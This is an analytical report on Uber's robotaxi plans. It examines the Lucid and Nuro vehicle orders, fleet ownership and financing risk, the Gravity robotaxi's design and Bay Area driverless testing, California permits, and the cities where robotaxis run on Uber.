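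When the analyst Justin Post asked about Lucid on Uber's August call, citing recent press reports, Khosrowshahi replied that Napoli was cutting costs and concentrating on the quality of the cars, steps he called tough but necessary. He described Uber's order as "guaranteed volume" and said that Nuro's and Lucid's engineers were working closely together and that the PIF was still backing Lucid. He argued that these were the right conditions for Lucid to deliver Uber's order.

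Khosrowshahi gave no production figures and did not say what Uber would do if Lucid failed. He referred to guaranteed volume, but Uber's minimum order for the Midsize applies only if Lucid can make the cars well and on time. The order therefore helps Lucid plan ahead while it is healthy, but offers little protection if the company starts to fail.

His point about the PIF has held up better. The fund had already agreed in April to buy $550 million of Lucid's preferred shares and lend it up to $500 million more. In November it added $1.75 billion to the loan. That gave Lucid access to about $3.75 billion, enough to keep it running into the fourth quarter of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026). Lucid (2026) also reported that it used 30 per cent less cash in the third quarter than in the second. The PIF has reason to want the partnership to work, because it is a large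 shareholder in Uber too and has a representative on Uber's board.

The November results were otherwise poor. Revenue was $350 million, about 12 per cent below analysts' expectations, although Lucid had warned that lower production would reduce it. Lucid's chief executive also said that the company had not known where its own cars were (Dent, 2026, *Lucid CEO says the company didn't know where its own cars were*, Engadget). This is worrying because Lucid's contract with Uber requires it to fill orders on time, although a business can fix bad stock records.

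Uber's order is not especially large for Lucid's factories. If Uber and its fleet operators spread their purchases evenly over each six-year period, they would buy about 1,700 Gravitys and 4,200 Midsizes a year. When the two periods overlap, the combined total would be about half of what Lucid would build in a year at its reduced third-quarter pace. Lucid could probably supply the Gravitys without bringing back the second shift.

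The Midsize is the harder part, because Lucid has to launch it and then stay in business long enough to build the robotaxi version. Lucid plans to start selling the ordinary car in the second half of 2027, just before its current funding is due to run out. The robotaxi version should follow about a year later. By then Lucid will need either strong sales of the ordinary Midsize or more money, most likely from the PIF. If Lucid gets neither, Uber may not have to pay for the cars Lucid fails to deliver, but Uber will have lost most of its $500 million investment and will need another carmaker for Nuro's software.

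## Who will own the vehicles and carry the risk?

Uber's contracts don't specify who will own most of the cars. Lucid's buyers are Uber and its fleet operators, and Rivian's are Uber or its fleet partners, so Uber could own all of these cars or only some. Fortune (2026) reported that the developers owned and ran the cars in Uber's earlier robotaxi deals.

Ownership matters because a car costs money even when it earns nothing. Human drivers bear that cost themselves, but the cost of an idle robotaxi falls on whoever owns it or has promised to pay for it.

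### What an owner pays for

Suppose a robotaxi costs $75,000, the middle of the range Khosrowshahi gave for the Lucid, and its owner runs it for five years and then sells it for $15,000. The lifespan and resale price are hypothetical. The car loses $60,000 in value over that time, or about $33 a day, whether or not it carries anyone. Charging, cleaning, insurance and repairs are extra costs.

S&P Global (2026) expects all robotaxis, even busy ones, to spend some time driving empty between passengers and to have hours when few people travel, though it thinks Uber's data may help the company manage both. Uber can also limit idle time by putting only as many robotaxis in a city as it needs during quiet hours and relying on human drivers for the extra demand at busy times such as Friday nights.

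The resale price is harder to control. Robotaxis have hardly any second-hand market yet, so a lender cannot look up what a five-year-old one is worth. A buyer would also need the developer's software to keep working, and Lucid is making its Gravity robotaxi only for Uber's service. If a much cheaper model came out in the third year, the resale price might turn out to be $5,000 instead of $15,000. An owner of 10,000 cars would then lose $100 million.

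### Who could own the cars

In August 2025 Khosrowshahi described three arrangements. Uber could pay vehicle owners a fixed rate, share revenue with fleet operators, or own vehicles itself and license the driving software, according to The Star's *Uber in talks with banks, private equity firms to fund robotaxi expansion* (2025).

Uber can carry the risk of idle time without owning the car. If it promises an owner $200 a day and the car brings in only $120 after other costs, Uber loses $80 and the owner still gets the full $200. If they share revenue instead, a slow day hurts both, but it hurts the owner more because the owner still has to pay for the car.

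Investors and lenders could also set up a separate company that buys robotaxis and rents them out. Its investors would normally take losses before its lenders did. But both groups might ask Uber to guarantee the rent or the resale price before they put money in, which would pass those risks back to Uber.

The table shows who would normally bear each cost. A contract can assign any of these costs to a different party, and Uber has published few details of its contracts.

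| Owner | Idle time | Repairs | Fall in resale value | A guaranteed order that nobody needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Uber | Uber, apart from faults under the carmaker's warranty | Uber | Uber, unless the carmaker has missed its conditions |
| Fleet operator | The operator, or Uber if it pays a fixed rate | The operator | The operator | The operator for cars it has ordered, and probably Uber for the rest |
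| AV developer | The developer, or Uber if it pays a fixed rate | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Separate company | Its investors, then its lenders, unless Uber guarantees the rent | The company or the fleet operator it hires | Its investors, then its lenders, unless Uber guarantees a price | Whoever signed the order, which may be Uber |

If robotaxis attract fewer riders than Uber hopes, fleet operators may not want their share of the Lucid order, and Lucid would then probably expect Uber to buy those cars. The conditions that Lucid listed for the Midsize order don't include weak demand for rides, though the deployment milestones that the Financial Times mentioned might give Uber a way out. Ten thousand unwanted cars at $75,000 each would cost Uber $750 million, minus whatever it could sell them for.

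Private owners are a more distant possibility. In November 2025 Khosrowshahi imagined that in ten years every new car could drive itself and its owner could offer it to a ride-hailing app, according to Uber's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). This would return Uber to something like its original business, but too late to help with the cars it has ordered for this decade.

### Hotels and data centres

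Uber plans to put in its own money first and attract outside investors later. On the same call, Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked who would own the fleets. Khosrowshahi said that Uber could use its balance sheet (its own cash and ability to borrow) "early on" to establish how much money the fleets made. Later, he expected investors to own them the way real estate investment trusts (REITs) own hotels. A REIT is a company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders.

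Khosrowshahi also expects the robotaxi business to "financialise" as data centres have, with fleet managers, institutional investors and private lenders helping to pay for the cars, the Financial Times reported.

The hotel and data centre comparisons imply different risks for Uber. A hotel chain often runs a building that a REIT owns, for a fee. When rooms are empty, the chain earns less, but the REIT bears most of the loss. With a data centre, a separate company typically borrows the money to build it, and a large technology company signs a long lease. Lenders accept this because the tenant must pay the rent whether or not it uses the computers.

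Uber would be better off earning fees on cars that other companies own, as hotel chains often do with hotels. Lenders would be safer if Uber leased the cars, particularly while they have little evidence of what a robotaxi earns. Under long leases, Uber would owe rent on cars it didn't own, and US accounting rules would generally require it to report that rent as a liability. Cars wear out much faster than hotel buildings, so lenders would want their money back within a few years.

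Uber has been looking for outside money for more than a year. In August 2025, Khosrowshahi said the company had talked to banks and private-equity firms and there would be "plenty of financing to go around" once Uber had proved how much a car could bring in per day, The Star reported. A year later, Uber was still "evaluating more efficient financing structures". It does not appear to have announced a signed deal by early December 2026.

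The delay is understandable, because Uber has little to show lenders so far. According to *Uber Earnings* (Szumski, 2026), a note for the investment research firm Morningstar, Uber expects to have only 700 autonomous vehicles on its app at the end of 2026. But the delay means Uber and its fleet partners will probably have to pay for the first cars themselves.

Some large investors are already backing fleet companies. In August 2026 Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, led a $250 million investment round in Moove, which finances and manages fleets, according to Economía Digital's *De Mubadala a Blackstone* (2026). If Moove spent it all on $75,000 robotaxis, it could buy about 3,300, less than 3 per cent of the 120,000 vehicles that partners have committed to Uber's network. Moove could buy more by borrowing, but the investment was in the company as a whole, not specifically for Uber's cars.

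### Does Uber's money attract other investors?

Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, said partners had raised $2.50 from others for every dollar Uber invested. Those partners develop driving software, so the figure does not show that anyone wants to buy fleets. An investor in a developer can make many times its money if the software succeeds, whereas the owner of a car can hope only for a steady income, minus depreciation.

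Waabi's fundraising in January 2026 shows how much the ratio of other investors' money to Uber's depends on what one counts. Waabi raised $750 million from investors including Uber, and Uber promised another $250 million linked to the deployment of robotaxis, Fortune (2026) reported. If one counts the whole $750 million as other investors' money, they put in $3 for each dollar from Uber. If Uber supplied $100 million of it, the figure falls to about $1.86. Waabi gets the $250 million only if it meets milestones, so the ratio would be much higher if Uber counted only money it had already paid.

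So $2.50 is a believable average, but Waabi's other backers included Volvo and Porsche, which, like Nvidia, might have invested without Uber.

### How many cars will Uber buy?

Buying all 120,000 vehicles at $75,000 each would cost Uber $9 billion, not counting any stakes in developers, but it is unlikely to buy them all. Its partners are supplying some of the cars, and Krishnamurthy said Uber would use its balance sheet "selectively".

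A better starting point is the 45,000 Lucid and Rivian cars that have a known buyer, which would cost about $3.4 billion at the same price. If fleet operators took half of them, Uber's share would be $1.7 billion. If Uber borrowed 80 per cent of that against its cars, it would need about $340 million in cash at the start and would owe lenders the rest.

Uber has not said how it will divide the orders with its fleet operators. It should probably plan for up to 45,000 cars and hope to own far fewer. It would have to buy 85,000, for about $6.4 billion, only if it also exercised the full Rivian option and no fleet operator took any of the cars.

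Little of this money is due soon. Uber expects about 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, which would cost $150 million even if it bought all of them. In a busy year such as 2029, Uber and its fleet operators would buy about 10,800 cars for roughly $810 million, assuming Lucid delivered at an even pace and Rivian supplied its first 10,000 cars over two years. Using the whole Rivian option in 2030 could add $3 billion, or less if the Rivian turns out to be cheaper than the Lucid.

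### Can Uber afford it?

Uber generated $10.1 billion of free cash flow in the year to June 2026, according to its August remarks. At the end of June it had $5.4 billion in cash and short-term investments that it was free to spend. It also held $12.5 billion of other investments, mostly in publicly traded companies, that it could sell if it had to.

Shareholders expect a large part of this money. Uber aims to spend about half of its free cash flow, or about $5 billion a year at the current rate, on share buybacks. It bought back about $3.5 billion of shares in the first half of 2026, but only $510 million of that in the second quarter, when it needed cash for Delivery Hero, a food-delivery company based in Berlin. Krishnamurthy told analysts that buybacks would recover within "months, not quarters", according to Uber's transcript.

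Uber spent about $4 billion on an economic interest of roughly 37 per cent in Delivery Hero, and it plans to complete the takeover in the second half of 2027. At the same price, the remaining 63 per cent would cost $6.8 billion. This is a rough estimate, because bidders usually pay extra for control and part of Uber's interest is in derivatives, contracts that can track a share price without requiring the full price up front. The takeover could easily cost more than all the cash Uber had in June.

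After $5 billion of buybacks, Uber would have about $5 billion a year left for robotaxis and other uses. Spending the $10 billion for robotaxis evenly over three years would leave about $1.7 billion a year, and spreading it over six years would leave about $3.3 billion. Uber can therefore pay for the robotaxis out of its yearly cash, but it can't also buy Delivery Hero that way unless it cuts its buybacks.

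Uber plans to borrow part of the money for Delivery Hero. It has told investors that it expects its total debt to stay below twice its yearly earnings, a ratio known as gross leverage. If Uber also borrowed to buy cars, that debt would normally count towards the same limit. Uber therefore has a good reason to seek outside investors, even though it has plenty of cash coming in.

The timing should help because Uber has to pay for Delivery Hero in 2027, when it will have few robotaxis to buy, and most of the large vehicle orders come later. Its payments for shares in developers are harder to predict because they depend on when each partner reaches its milestones.

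### How the spending reaches the accounts

If Uber bought 1,000 robotaxis for $75 million, its free cash flow would fall by the full $75 million when it paid. Its profit would fall more slowly, because accountants spread the cars' loss in value, called depreciation, over their working lives. If Uber used the cars for five years and then sold them for $15,000 each, depreciation would be $12 million a year.

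After three years, Uber's accounts would still list these cars at $39 million. If a cheaper model had cut what they could earn and they were worth only $20 million, Uber might have to report a further loss of $19 million. It would spend no more cash at that point, since it had already paid for the cars.

Owning the cars could also make adjusted EBITDA, one of Uber's preferred profit measures, look better than renting them would, because that measure excludes depreciation but normally deducts rent. In the third quarter of 2026, adjusted EBITDA was $3.0 billion, according to secwatch.observer, while Uber's adjusted operating income, which deducts depreciation, was $2.3 billion. As Uber buys more cars, adjusted operating income will better reflect their cost.

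When Uber buys shares in developers, the purchase affects neither operating profit nor free cash flow, so neither figure will reflect the $2.5 billion or more that Uber expects to spend on stakes. Changes in the value of those stakes do affect net profit. After the $1.6 billion gain in the second quarter of 2026, Uber's shareholdings of all kinds reduced its pre-tax profit by $476 million in the third.

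A promise to buy cars usually doesn't affect profit or cash until the cars arrive, so investors can see good results for several years while large bills are still to come.

### Will Uber stay asset-light?

Walter Piecyk of LightShed Partners told the Financial Times that the robotaxi deals were "step one in a complete narrative change" and that Uber was easing investors into the idea that it would own fleets. Nick Jones, an analyst at BNP Paribas, said investors had mixed views about the idea. Jones asked whether Uber could spend heavily on vehicles and then pull back, or would "end up becoming a more structurally capital-intensive company", one that always needs a lot of money for equipment.

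Szumski thinks the best partnerships for Uber are those in which someone else owns the cars. But Waymo has increasingly entered new American cities without Uber, and Szumski thinks this makes Uber more likely to have to finance vehicles and keep them on its own balance sheet. Szumski also worries that a shortage of drivers outside the United States could push Uber to adopt robotaxis faster than it would like, and on worse terms.

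Jones's question is largely about replacing old cars. If robotaxis last five years, a fleet of 45,000 needs 9,000 replacements a year to stay the same size. That would cost $675 million a year, twice what Uber spent on property and equipment in 2025. A fleet of 120,000 would need $1.8 billion a year, about a third of Uber's 2025 operating profit, before counting anything the cars earn.

Even with all 120,000 cars, Uber's capital spending would be only about 4% of its 2025 revenue, though that is roughly six times the present level.

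Uber has responded to the analysts that it is paying to get the market started and that others will take over. Krishnamurthy also pointed out that Uber's 20 largest American cities bring in only 30 per cent of its US gross bookings and 25 per cent of its profits. These figures are a good reason to doubt that robotaxis will soon change the whole company, because robotaxis are starting mostly in big cities and drivers will keep supplying their own cars everywhere else.

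The promise that others will take over is less convincing because it depends on the robotaxis doing well. If they earn good money, Uber should be able to sell its cars to investors and recover its capital. If they earn little, investors will stay away. Uber is therefore most likely to still own the fleets when they are worth least, and it can then pull back only by selling the cars cheaply or running them until they wear out.

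Uber could absorb a failure at the scale of its early orders. If it sold 20,000 cars for half what it paid, it would lose $750 million, less than one month's free cash flow. The same loss per car on 120,000 cars would total $4.5 billion, so the risk becomes serious if Uber keeps buying for years and the outside investors never invest.

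## How does the Lucid and Nuro robotaxi work, and how did the San Francisco tests go?

Uber's largest robotaxi order is for a car that Lucid builds and Nuro's software drives. Passengers will be able to book it only through Uber's app. On 24 November 2026, the three companies announced that they had started testing it on public roads in the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody in the driver's seat. As of early December, the public could not yet ride in it. The companies expect to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027; they had earlier planned to do so by the end of 2026.

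### The car

The robotaxi is a modified Gravity, a three-row electric SUV that Lucid also sells to private buyers. In *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*, Kothari puts the ordinary version's starting price at $81,750. Even without self-driving equipment, that is more than the $70,000 to $80,000 Khosrowshahi gave in August for the Lucid robotaxi. Either Uber pays well below the list price, or Khosrowshahi was thinking partly of the cheaper Midsize.

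The ordinary Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a full battery, and a fast charger can add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes. A taxi that covers 250 miles a day could work all day and charge when few people want rides. The robotaxi's range may be shorter because it carries extra equipment, but Lucid has not said by how much.

The car has cameras, lidar and radar, according to Lucid (2026). Cameras can read traffic lights and road signs but work poorly in glare and darkness. Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, so it works at night, but heavy rain or fog can scatter the light. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog more easily, and directly measures how fast an object is approaching, but it gives only a coarse outline of the object. Some sensors are in the car's body, and others are in a low module on the roof that the companies call the halo. An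 Nvidia computer inside the car, the Drive AGX Thor, processes the readings, so the car can brake without waiting for a data centre.

Lucid installs this equipment on its production line in Casa Grande, Arizona, according to Nuro. Buying finished cars and rebuilding them costs more and takes longer. Lucid's finance chief, Taoufiq Boussaid, said the Gravity "required minimal changes" to work as a robotaxi because it already had the necessary backup systems, EVMagz reported. That may be true of the steering and brakes, but the sensors and computer still add to the price.

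Backup systems matter more in a car without a driver. If the power assistance for the brakes fails in an ordinary car, the driver can press the pedal harder, but a robotaxi needs another way to stop. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) describes duplicate sensors for the steering and brakes, and a "fail-operational" braking system, meaning that it can still stop the car after one component breaks. NVIDIA's *A Force to Be Reckoned With* describes two further backups on Lucid's consumer cars, a second power supply and a ring-shaped data network in which signals can travel the other way if a cable breaks.

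These precautions are sensible, and other robotaxis have similar ones. But Lucid published no failure rates or test results with its description, so outsiders cannot judge how well the backups work.

The cabin holds up to six passengers. Screens let them adjust the heating, seats and music, contact support or ask the car to pull over.

### One trip, from request to drop-off

Suppose the service has opened and a woman in Palo Alto orders a ride to neighboring Mountain View. Uber's software sets the fare and looks for a free car. A robotaxi can take the trip only if the whole route is inside the area where it may operate. Otherwise, Uber has to send a human driver.

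Uber sends the pickup point to the car, and Nuro's software drives it there. Lights on the halo show the passenger's initials so she can tell which car at the kerb is hers.

Nuro's software then has three main jobs. The first is perception, or combining the sensor readings into a picture of the lanes, vehicles and people around the car. The second is predicting what each vehicle and person might do next. A man standing at a crossing, for instance, may wait or step into the road. The third is planning a path and speed that will be safe in either case. Uber's own system failed at both perception and prediction in the 2018 crash in Tempe.

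Older self-driving systems handled these jobs with separate programs. Nuro uses an end-to-end model, a single AI system that learns from examples to turn sensor readings into driving decisions. Such a model can handle situations that no programmer anticipated, but its developers may struggle to explain a particular mistake. Nuro therefore combines it with "clear, verifiable safety logic", according to Lucid (2026). This logic could include a fixed rule that rejects any plan from the model to enter an occupied crossing.

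Suppose the man steps out when the car is 30 metres from the crossing and travelling at 25 miles per hour, or about 11 metres per second. To stop by the crossing, the car must decelerate at the square of its speed divided by twice the distance, or about 2 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. At 45 miles per hour, it would have to brake more than three times as hard to stop in the same distance.

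Nuro's software requests the deceleration, and Lucid's system calculates how to produce it. An electric car can slow down by using its motors as generators, which returns energy to the battery, or by pressing brake pads against discs. When the battery is nearly full, the motors can return less energy, so the brake pads have to do more of the braking. Separating the request from the braking should help engineers investigate incidents. If a car stops too late, they can check whether Nuro's software requested braking too late or Lucid's brakes delivered too little.

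While the car waits, a cabin screen shows its planned path and the words "Waiting for pedestrians". An unexplained stop can be alarming, and GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) points out that someone in the back may not be able to see the person in front of the car and has no driver to ask.

In most robotaxi services, if roadworks block the street and the software cannot find a way through, the car stops and a remote worker looks through its cameras and suggests a route. The software still does the driving. In their joint announcement in January, the companies mentioned the support button but did not specify which company would provide this remote help. Nuro seems the natural choice for questions about driving, since its software has to act on the answers, and Uber for questions about fares and lost phones.

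At the destination, Nuro's software finds a place to stop, and Uber charges the passenger's card. Uber or one of its fleet partners then has to clean and recharge the car.

The trip may take longer than it would with a human driver. Khosrowshahi, speaking about robotaxis in general, told analysts in August that autonomous vehicles were "to some extent" slower than people, according to Uber's transcript.

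### From the first test cars to an empty driver's seat

Lucid delivered the first test cars in September 2025, and Uber planned for a test fleet of more than a hundred, Transport Topics reported. In October the companies chose the Bay Area for their first launch. They used public roads and test tracks, including Nuro's own track in Las Vegas, according to Lucid. In December Nuro began testing the cars in autonomous mode on Bay Area roads, with safety operators on board.

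In early April 2026 the cars started carrying Uber employees, whom Electrek (2026) described as "a select group of riders". The employees ordered the cars through the Uber app in the Bay Area, and every ride had a safety operator behind the wheel. TNW's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* reported that a public launch would follow later in 2026.

It is unclear how many cars carried employees. Lucid had delivered 75 test cars by early May, according to Electrek, but Nuro was using them in several American cities, and some may never have carried a passenger.

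Employee rides help find practical problems, such as awkward pickup points or a confusing screen, but they are a weaker test of whether the public will like the service. Uber's staff had reasons to be patient with a new Uber product and knew that someone was ready to take the wheel.

Also in April, California allowed Nuro to test the Gravity without a safety operator, but Nuro did not do so on public roads for another seven months. It first ran driverless tests on the Las Vegas track, including encounters with pedestrians and with other road users who failed to give way (Faisal, 2026, *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver*). Nuro also ran large numbers of simulations. Engineers can repeat a dangerous situation many times on a track or in a simulator without putting anyone at risk, but they can test only the situations they thought of or had already recorded.

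In June the companies still expected to launch in the Bay Area in 2026, and they chose Houston as their second city, with a launch planned for mid-2027, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Uber, Nuro, Lucid plan Houston robo-taxi rollout by 2027*. On 5 August Khosrowshahi still included the Bay Area among the launches due by the end of the year.

The companies moved the date in their November announcement. They had begun driverless testing in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and planned to add more Bay Area cities in 2027. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that employees would be the first to ride without a safety operator, "in the coming months".

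All four cities are in Silicon Valley, more than 25 miles south of San Francisco, and their streets are generally wider and less crowded than those in the centre of San Francisco. Good results there would be encouraging but would not show that the car could handle San Francisco's steep hills and double-parked delivery vans. Waymo already runs a paid driverless service across much of the same area, Faisal reported, so Uber will face a competitor there from the start.

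Kothari reported that the driverless tests included more than 100 Gravitys, with better hardware and software than the earlier test cars. The number without safety operators was probably smaller, because Lucid had delivered just over 100 cars for the whole programme and, according to GeekRadar, those in Houston still had operators on board.

A delay of about one quarter is small for a project like this, and Nuro was right not to remove the safety operators just to meet a deadline. But the November announcement did not explain the cause, which could have been software, permits or Lucid's factory. An Uber spokesperson said in 2025 that the cars for public rides would be separate from the test fleet, so Lucid also has to build those cars before the service can open at any size.

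### What the test data can and cannot show

The companies do not appear to have published the Gravity fleet's mileage, crashes or disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the software stops driving because it has failed or the safety operator has taken over. Without these figures, outsiders know which milestones the programme has reached but not how well the cars drove.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses companies to test self-driving cars, should release some data. When Nuro received an earlier driverless permit in 2020, it had to report any collision within 10 days and disengagements once a year, according to Techwire. The Gravity's road tests began in December 2025, so a full year of results could not have been available before the end of 2026.

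The reports cover only public roads in California, according to a Movemnt article on the 2024 figures. They exclude private tracks, other states and simulations, so Nuro's work in Las Vegas and Houston would not count. Companies reported about 4 million test miles in California in 2024, less than half the total for 2023. It is hard to judge progress from that drop alone, because a company's test mileage can fall when it gives up or when it moves its cars into a paid service.

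Disengagements are even harder to compare, because they depend on when operators are told to take over. If two fleets with identical software each drive 10,000 miles, operators told to take over at the first sign of trouble might do so 20 times, while operators told to wait until a crash looks likely might do so twice. The second fleet's disengagement rate would be ten times lower, but it may have taken more risks. The routes matter too, since a mile on an empty road at night is much easier than a mile past a school at closing time. Once the safety operator has gone, nobody is in the car to take over, so the count no longer measures the same thing.

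Crash reports are more useful because it is harder to choose a definition that leaves out a collision, but a fleet of this size drives too little to measure the risk of serious crashes well. If 100 cars each covered 100 miles a day, they would drive 3.65 million miles in a year. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so about 0.04 deaths would be expected if humans drove the same distance. A year without a death would be normal for human drivers too, so it could not show that the system was better at avoiding deaths. The reports could still reveal a system that is much worse than human drivers, particularly if it had many minor collisions.

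Nuro already had experience with driverless vehicles. When the partnership began in July 2025, its co-founder Jiajun Zhu cited "five years of driverless deployments" in several cities and states, in an announcement that the law firm O'Melveny reproduced. Much of that earlier work was with small delivery robots that carried groceries, not passengers. An older California DMV list gives a limit of 25 to 35 miles per hour for Nuro's driverless vehicles. The Gravity's limit is 45 miles per hour, and at that speed a car needs about 65 per cent more distance to stop than at 35 with the same braking. The delivery work probably taught Nuro a good deal about running vehicles without drivers, but it is only partial evidence of how well Nuro can run a heavier, faster vehicle with people inside.

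### The permits Nuro has and the ones it still needs

In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on San Francisco's streets without the permits it needed, and the DMV ordered them off the road about a week later, Maxwell recalled. This time, Nuro is applying for the permits.

A robotaxi service in California needs permission from two agencies. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates ride-hailing, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them.

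The DMV has three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment, according to an article by Nuro's legal chief, David Estrada, quoted in Robotics and Automation News (2021). Nuro has been through all three with its delivery vehicles and has reached the second with the Gravity. Its current permit covers Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, day or night, at up to 45 miles per hour, according to Electrek. InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For* reports that the permit also allows testing in light rain and fog. San Francisco is a separate county, so Nuro would need wider permission to send driverless cars there.

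The CPUC has four programmes, which differ in whether a safety driver is on board and whether the company may charge. It calls services with a safety driver "drivered" and those without one "driverless" (Inside Global Tech, 2022). Pilot permits allow only free rides, while deployment permits allow fares and shared trips. Nuro received a Drivered Pilot permit in May 2026, according to *California approves Nuro for autonomous robotaxi pilot testing* (Awan, 2026). The employee rides had started a month earlier, so the companies presumably treated them as internal testing and not as a passenger service.

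| Permit | Safety driver on board? | What it allows | Nuro's position with the Gravity, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV testing with a driver | Yes | Road tests | Held |
| DMV driverless testing | No | Road tests in approved areas | Held since April 2026 |
| DMV deployment | Not required | Public use outside a test programme | None announced |
| CPUC Drivered Pilot | Yes | Free passenger rides | Held since May 2026 |
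| CPUC Driverless Pilot | No | Free passenger rides | None announced |
| CPUC Drivered Deployment | Yes | Paid and shared rides | None announced |
| CPUC Driverless Deployment | No | Paid and shared rides | None announced |

One of Nuro's two 2026 permits lets it run empty cars without a safety driver, and the other lets it carry passengers only with a safety driver on board. Neither allows it to sell rides to the public, Future Transport News noted. Lucid and Uber do not appear to hold self-driving permits for this programme, and Uber's permission to run its ordinary ride-hailing business does not cover the robotaxi.

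Nuro still needs deployment permits from both the DMV and the CPUC for the companies' planned paid driverless service. It must get the DMV permit first, because the CPUC requires that permit for paid service. The CPUC also requires driverless operators to submit a plan for protecting passengers and file quarterly reports. Permits can come with tight limits. In 2022, the CPUC let Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, charge for rides with a safety driver in San Francisco only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and at no more than 30 miles per hour. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* later listed that permit as suspended.

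Waymo's record suggests that the new launch date is ambitious. The CPUC approved Waymo's Driverless Pilot permit in November 2022 and let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, nearly nine months later, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Nuro had about four months between its November announcement and the end of March 2027, and it had not announced a Driverless Pilot permit. It may move faster than Waymo, since both agencies now have years of experience with robotaxis. If the deployment permits are late, the companies could still open on time by offering free rides or keeping safety drivers in the cars. They would need further CPUC permission to offer free rides without a driver or to charge for rides with one.

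## How many robotaxis are running on Uber, and in which cities?

The delay in the Bay Area means one fewer city will count towards Uber's target for 2026. In August the company had robotaxis in seven cities and was aiming for as many as 15 by the end of the year. In November it said it expected to have about 700 robotaxis on its app by then, or 0.6 per cent of the 120,000 that partners have committed.

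### The seven cities

Khosrowshahi did not name the seven cities in his August remarks, but Uber's other announcements suggest which they were. In November 2025, in remarks quoted by TipRanks, Uber said it had launched in Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh, with Dallas and Dubai still to come. Both have since opened. The seventh would be Las Vegas, where Motional, a Hyundai-controlled developer, joined the Uber app in March 2026.

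| City | Partner | When robotaxis joined Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | By November 2025 |
| Atlanta | Waymo | By November 2025 |
| Austin | Waymo | By November 2025 |
| Riyadh | WeRide | By November 2025 |
| Dallas | Avride | After the November 2025 list |
| Dubai | WeRide | After the November 2025 list |
| Las Vegas | Motional, then Zoox | March 2026 (Motional), November 2026 (Zoox) |

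The list could be off by one city because Uber also planned to launch in Arlington, next to Dallas, and may count the two together or separately. Phoenix, where Uber began offering rides in Waymo's cars in 2023, was not on the November 2025 list, so the service there had presumably ended.

A city can count as live while its robotaxis still carry safety operators, so the number of live cities is a poor measure of Uber's partners' progress in removing them. Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta have no operators, but if Las Vegas was one of the seven live cities in August, it was counted while every Motional car there had a person behind the wheel.

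### What changed in Las Vegas

Zoox began accepting Uber passengers in Las Vegas in November. *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) describes its fleet as limited. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and its four passengers sit facing each other. On 2 December, Motional removed the safety operators from its electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s on Uber.

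Las Vegas became the first American city where Uber customers can get a driverless car from either of two developers, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026). As with Waymo's cars in Phoenix, customers order an ordinary ride, and if the app offers a robotaxi, they can turn it down. A robotaxi costs nothing extra.

Motional picks up riders on the Las Vegas Strip, including at casino pickup zones, and in Downtown and the Town Square shopping area. The cars do not yet go to the airport. Motional is starting with a small fleet, and neither it nor Hyundai appears to have said how many cars that includes.

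Motional took a long time to remove its human operators. It had been testing with Uber in Las Vegas since 2022, with people on board who could take control, according to TechSpot's *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter* (2026). The company nearly failed in 2024 and had to restart. Its December launch is progress, but it does not add a city to Uber's total.

### From "at least 10" to "as many as 15"

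In November 2025, Uber set its first target for 2026, expecting to be live in "at least 10 cities" by the end of that year. By April 2026 the target had risen to at least 15, about half of them in the United States, according to S&P Global. In August Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber was "on track for as many as 15".

Uber seems to have become more cautious between April and August, as its target went from a minimum ("at least 15") to a maximum ("as many as 15"). The change may be smaller than it looks, because the April wording is S&P Global's and not a quotation from Uber. The August wording was easy to misread. *Uber Q2* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reported that Uber planned to add eight more cities by the end of the year, when eight was the most Uber hoped to add.

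Uber and its partners had named at least ten further cities or regions as possible launches:

- **Europe:** London, Madrid, Munich, Zagreb and Zurich
- **Asia:** Hong Kong and Tokyo
- **United States:** Houston, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area

Two of the ten have since been delayed or become less certain. The Bay Area has moved to 2027, and Nuro and Lucid don't plan to open in Houston until the middle of that year, although another partner could start there sooner. If neither opens this year, Uber would need all eight of the others to reach 15. Los Angeles is also doubtful because Zoox and Nvidia's partners plan to start there in 2027, so Volkswagen is the most likely partner to open there this year. Uber had also given itself until 2027 to open in Munich.

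Some of these cities may have opened since August, so the total in early December could well be above seven. Uber looks unlikely to reach fifteen with less than a month left. The original target of ten is much easier, because Uber would need only three new cities, and a small pilot with safety operators in each would probably be enough.

None of the seventeen launch locations named so far is in India, Brazil or Canada, where Uber is short of drivers. Khosrowshahi partly blamed that shortage for slower growth in ride bookings in the third quarter, *Uber : réservations en hausse, robotaxis en ligne de mire* reports (Tessier, 2026).

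### The 700 cars

Until November, Uber had told investors about cities and commitments but not how many robotaxis were on its app. Tessier reports that the company then disclosed its goal of about 700 for the first time.

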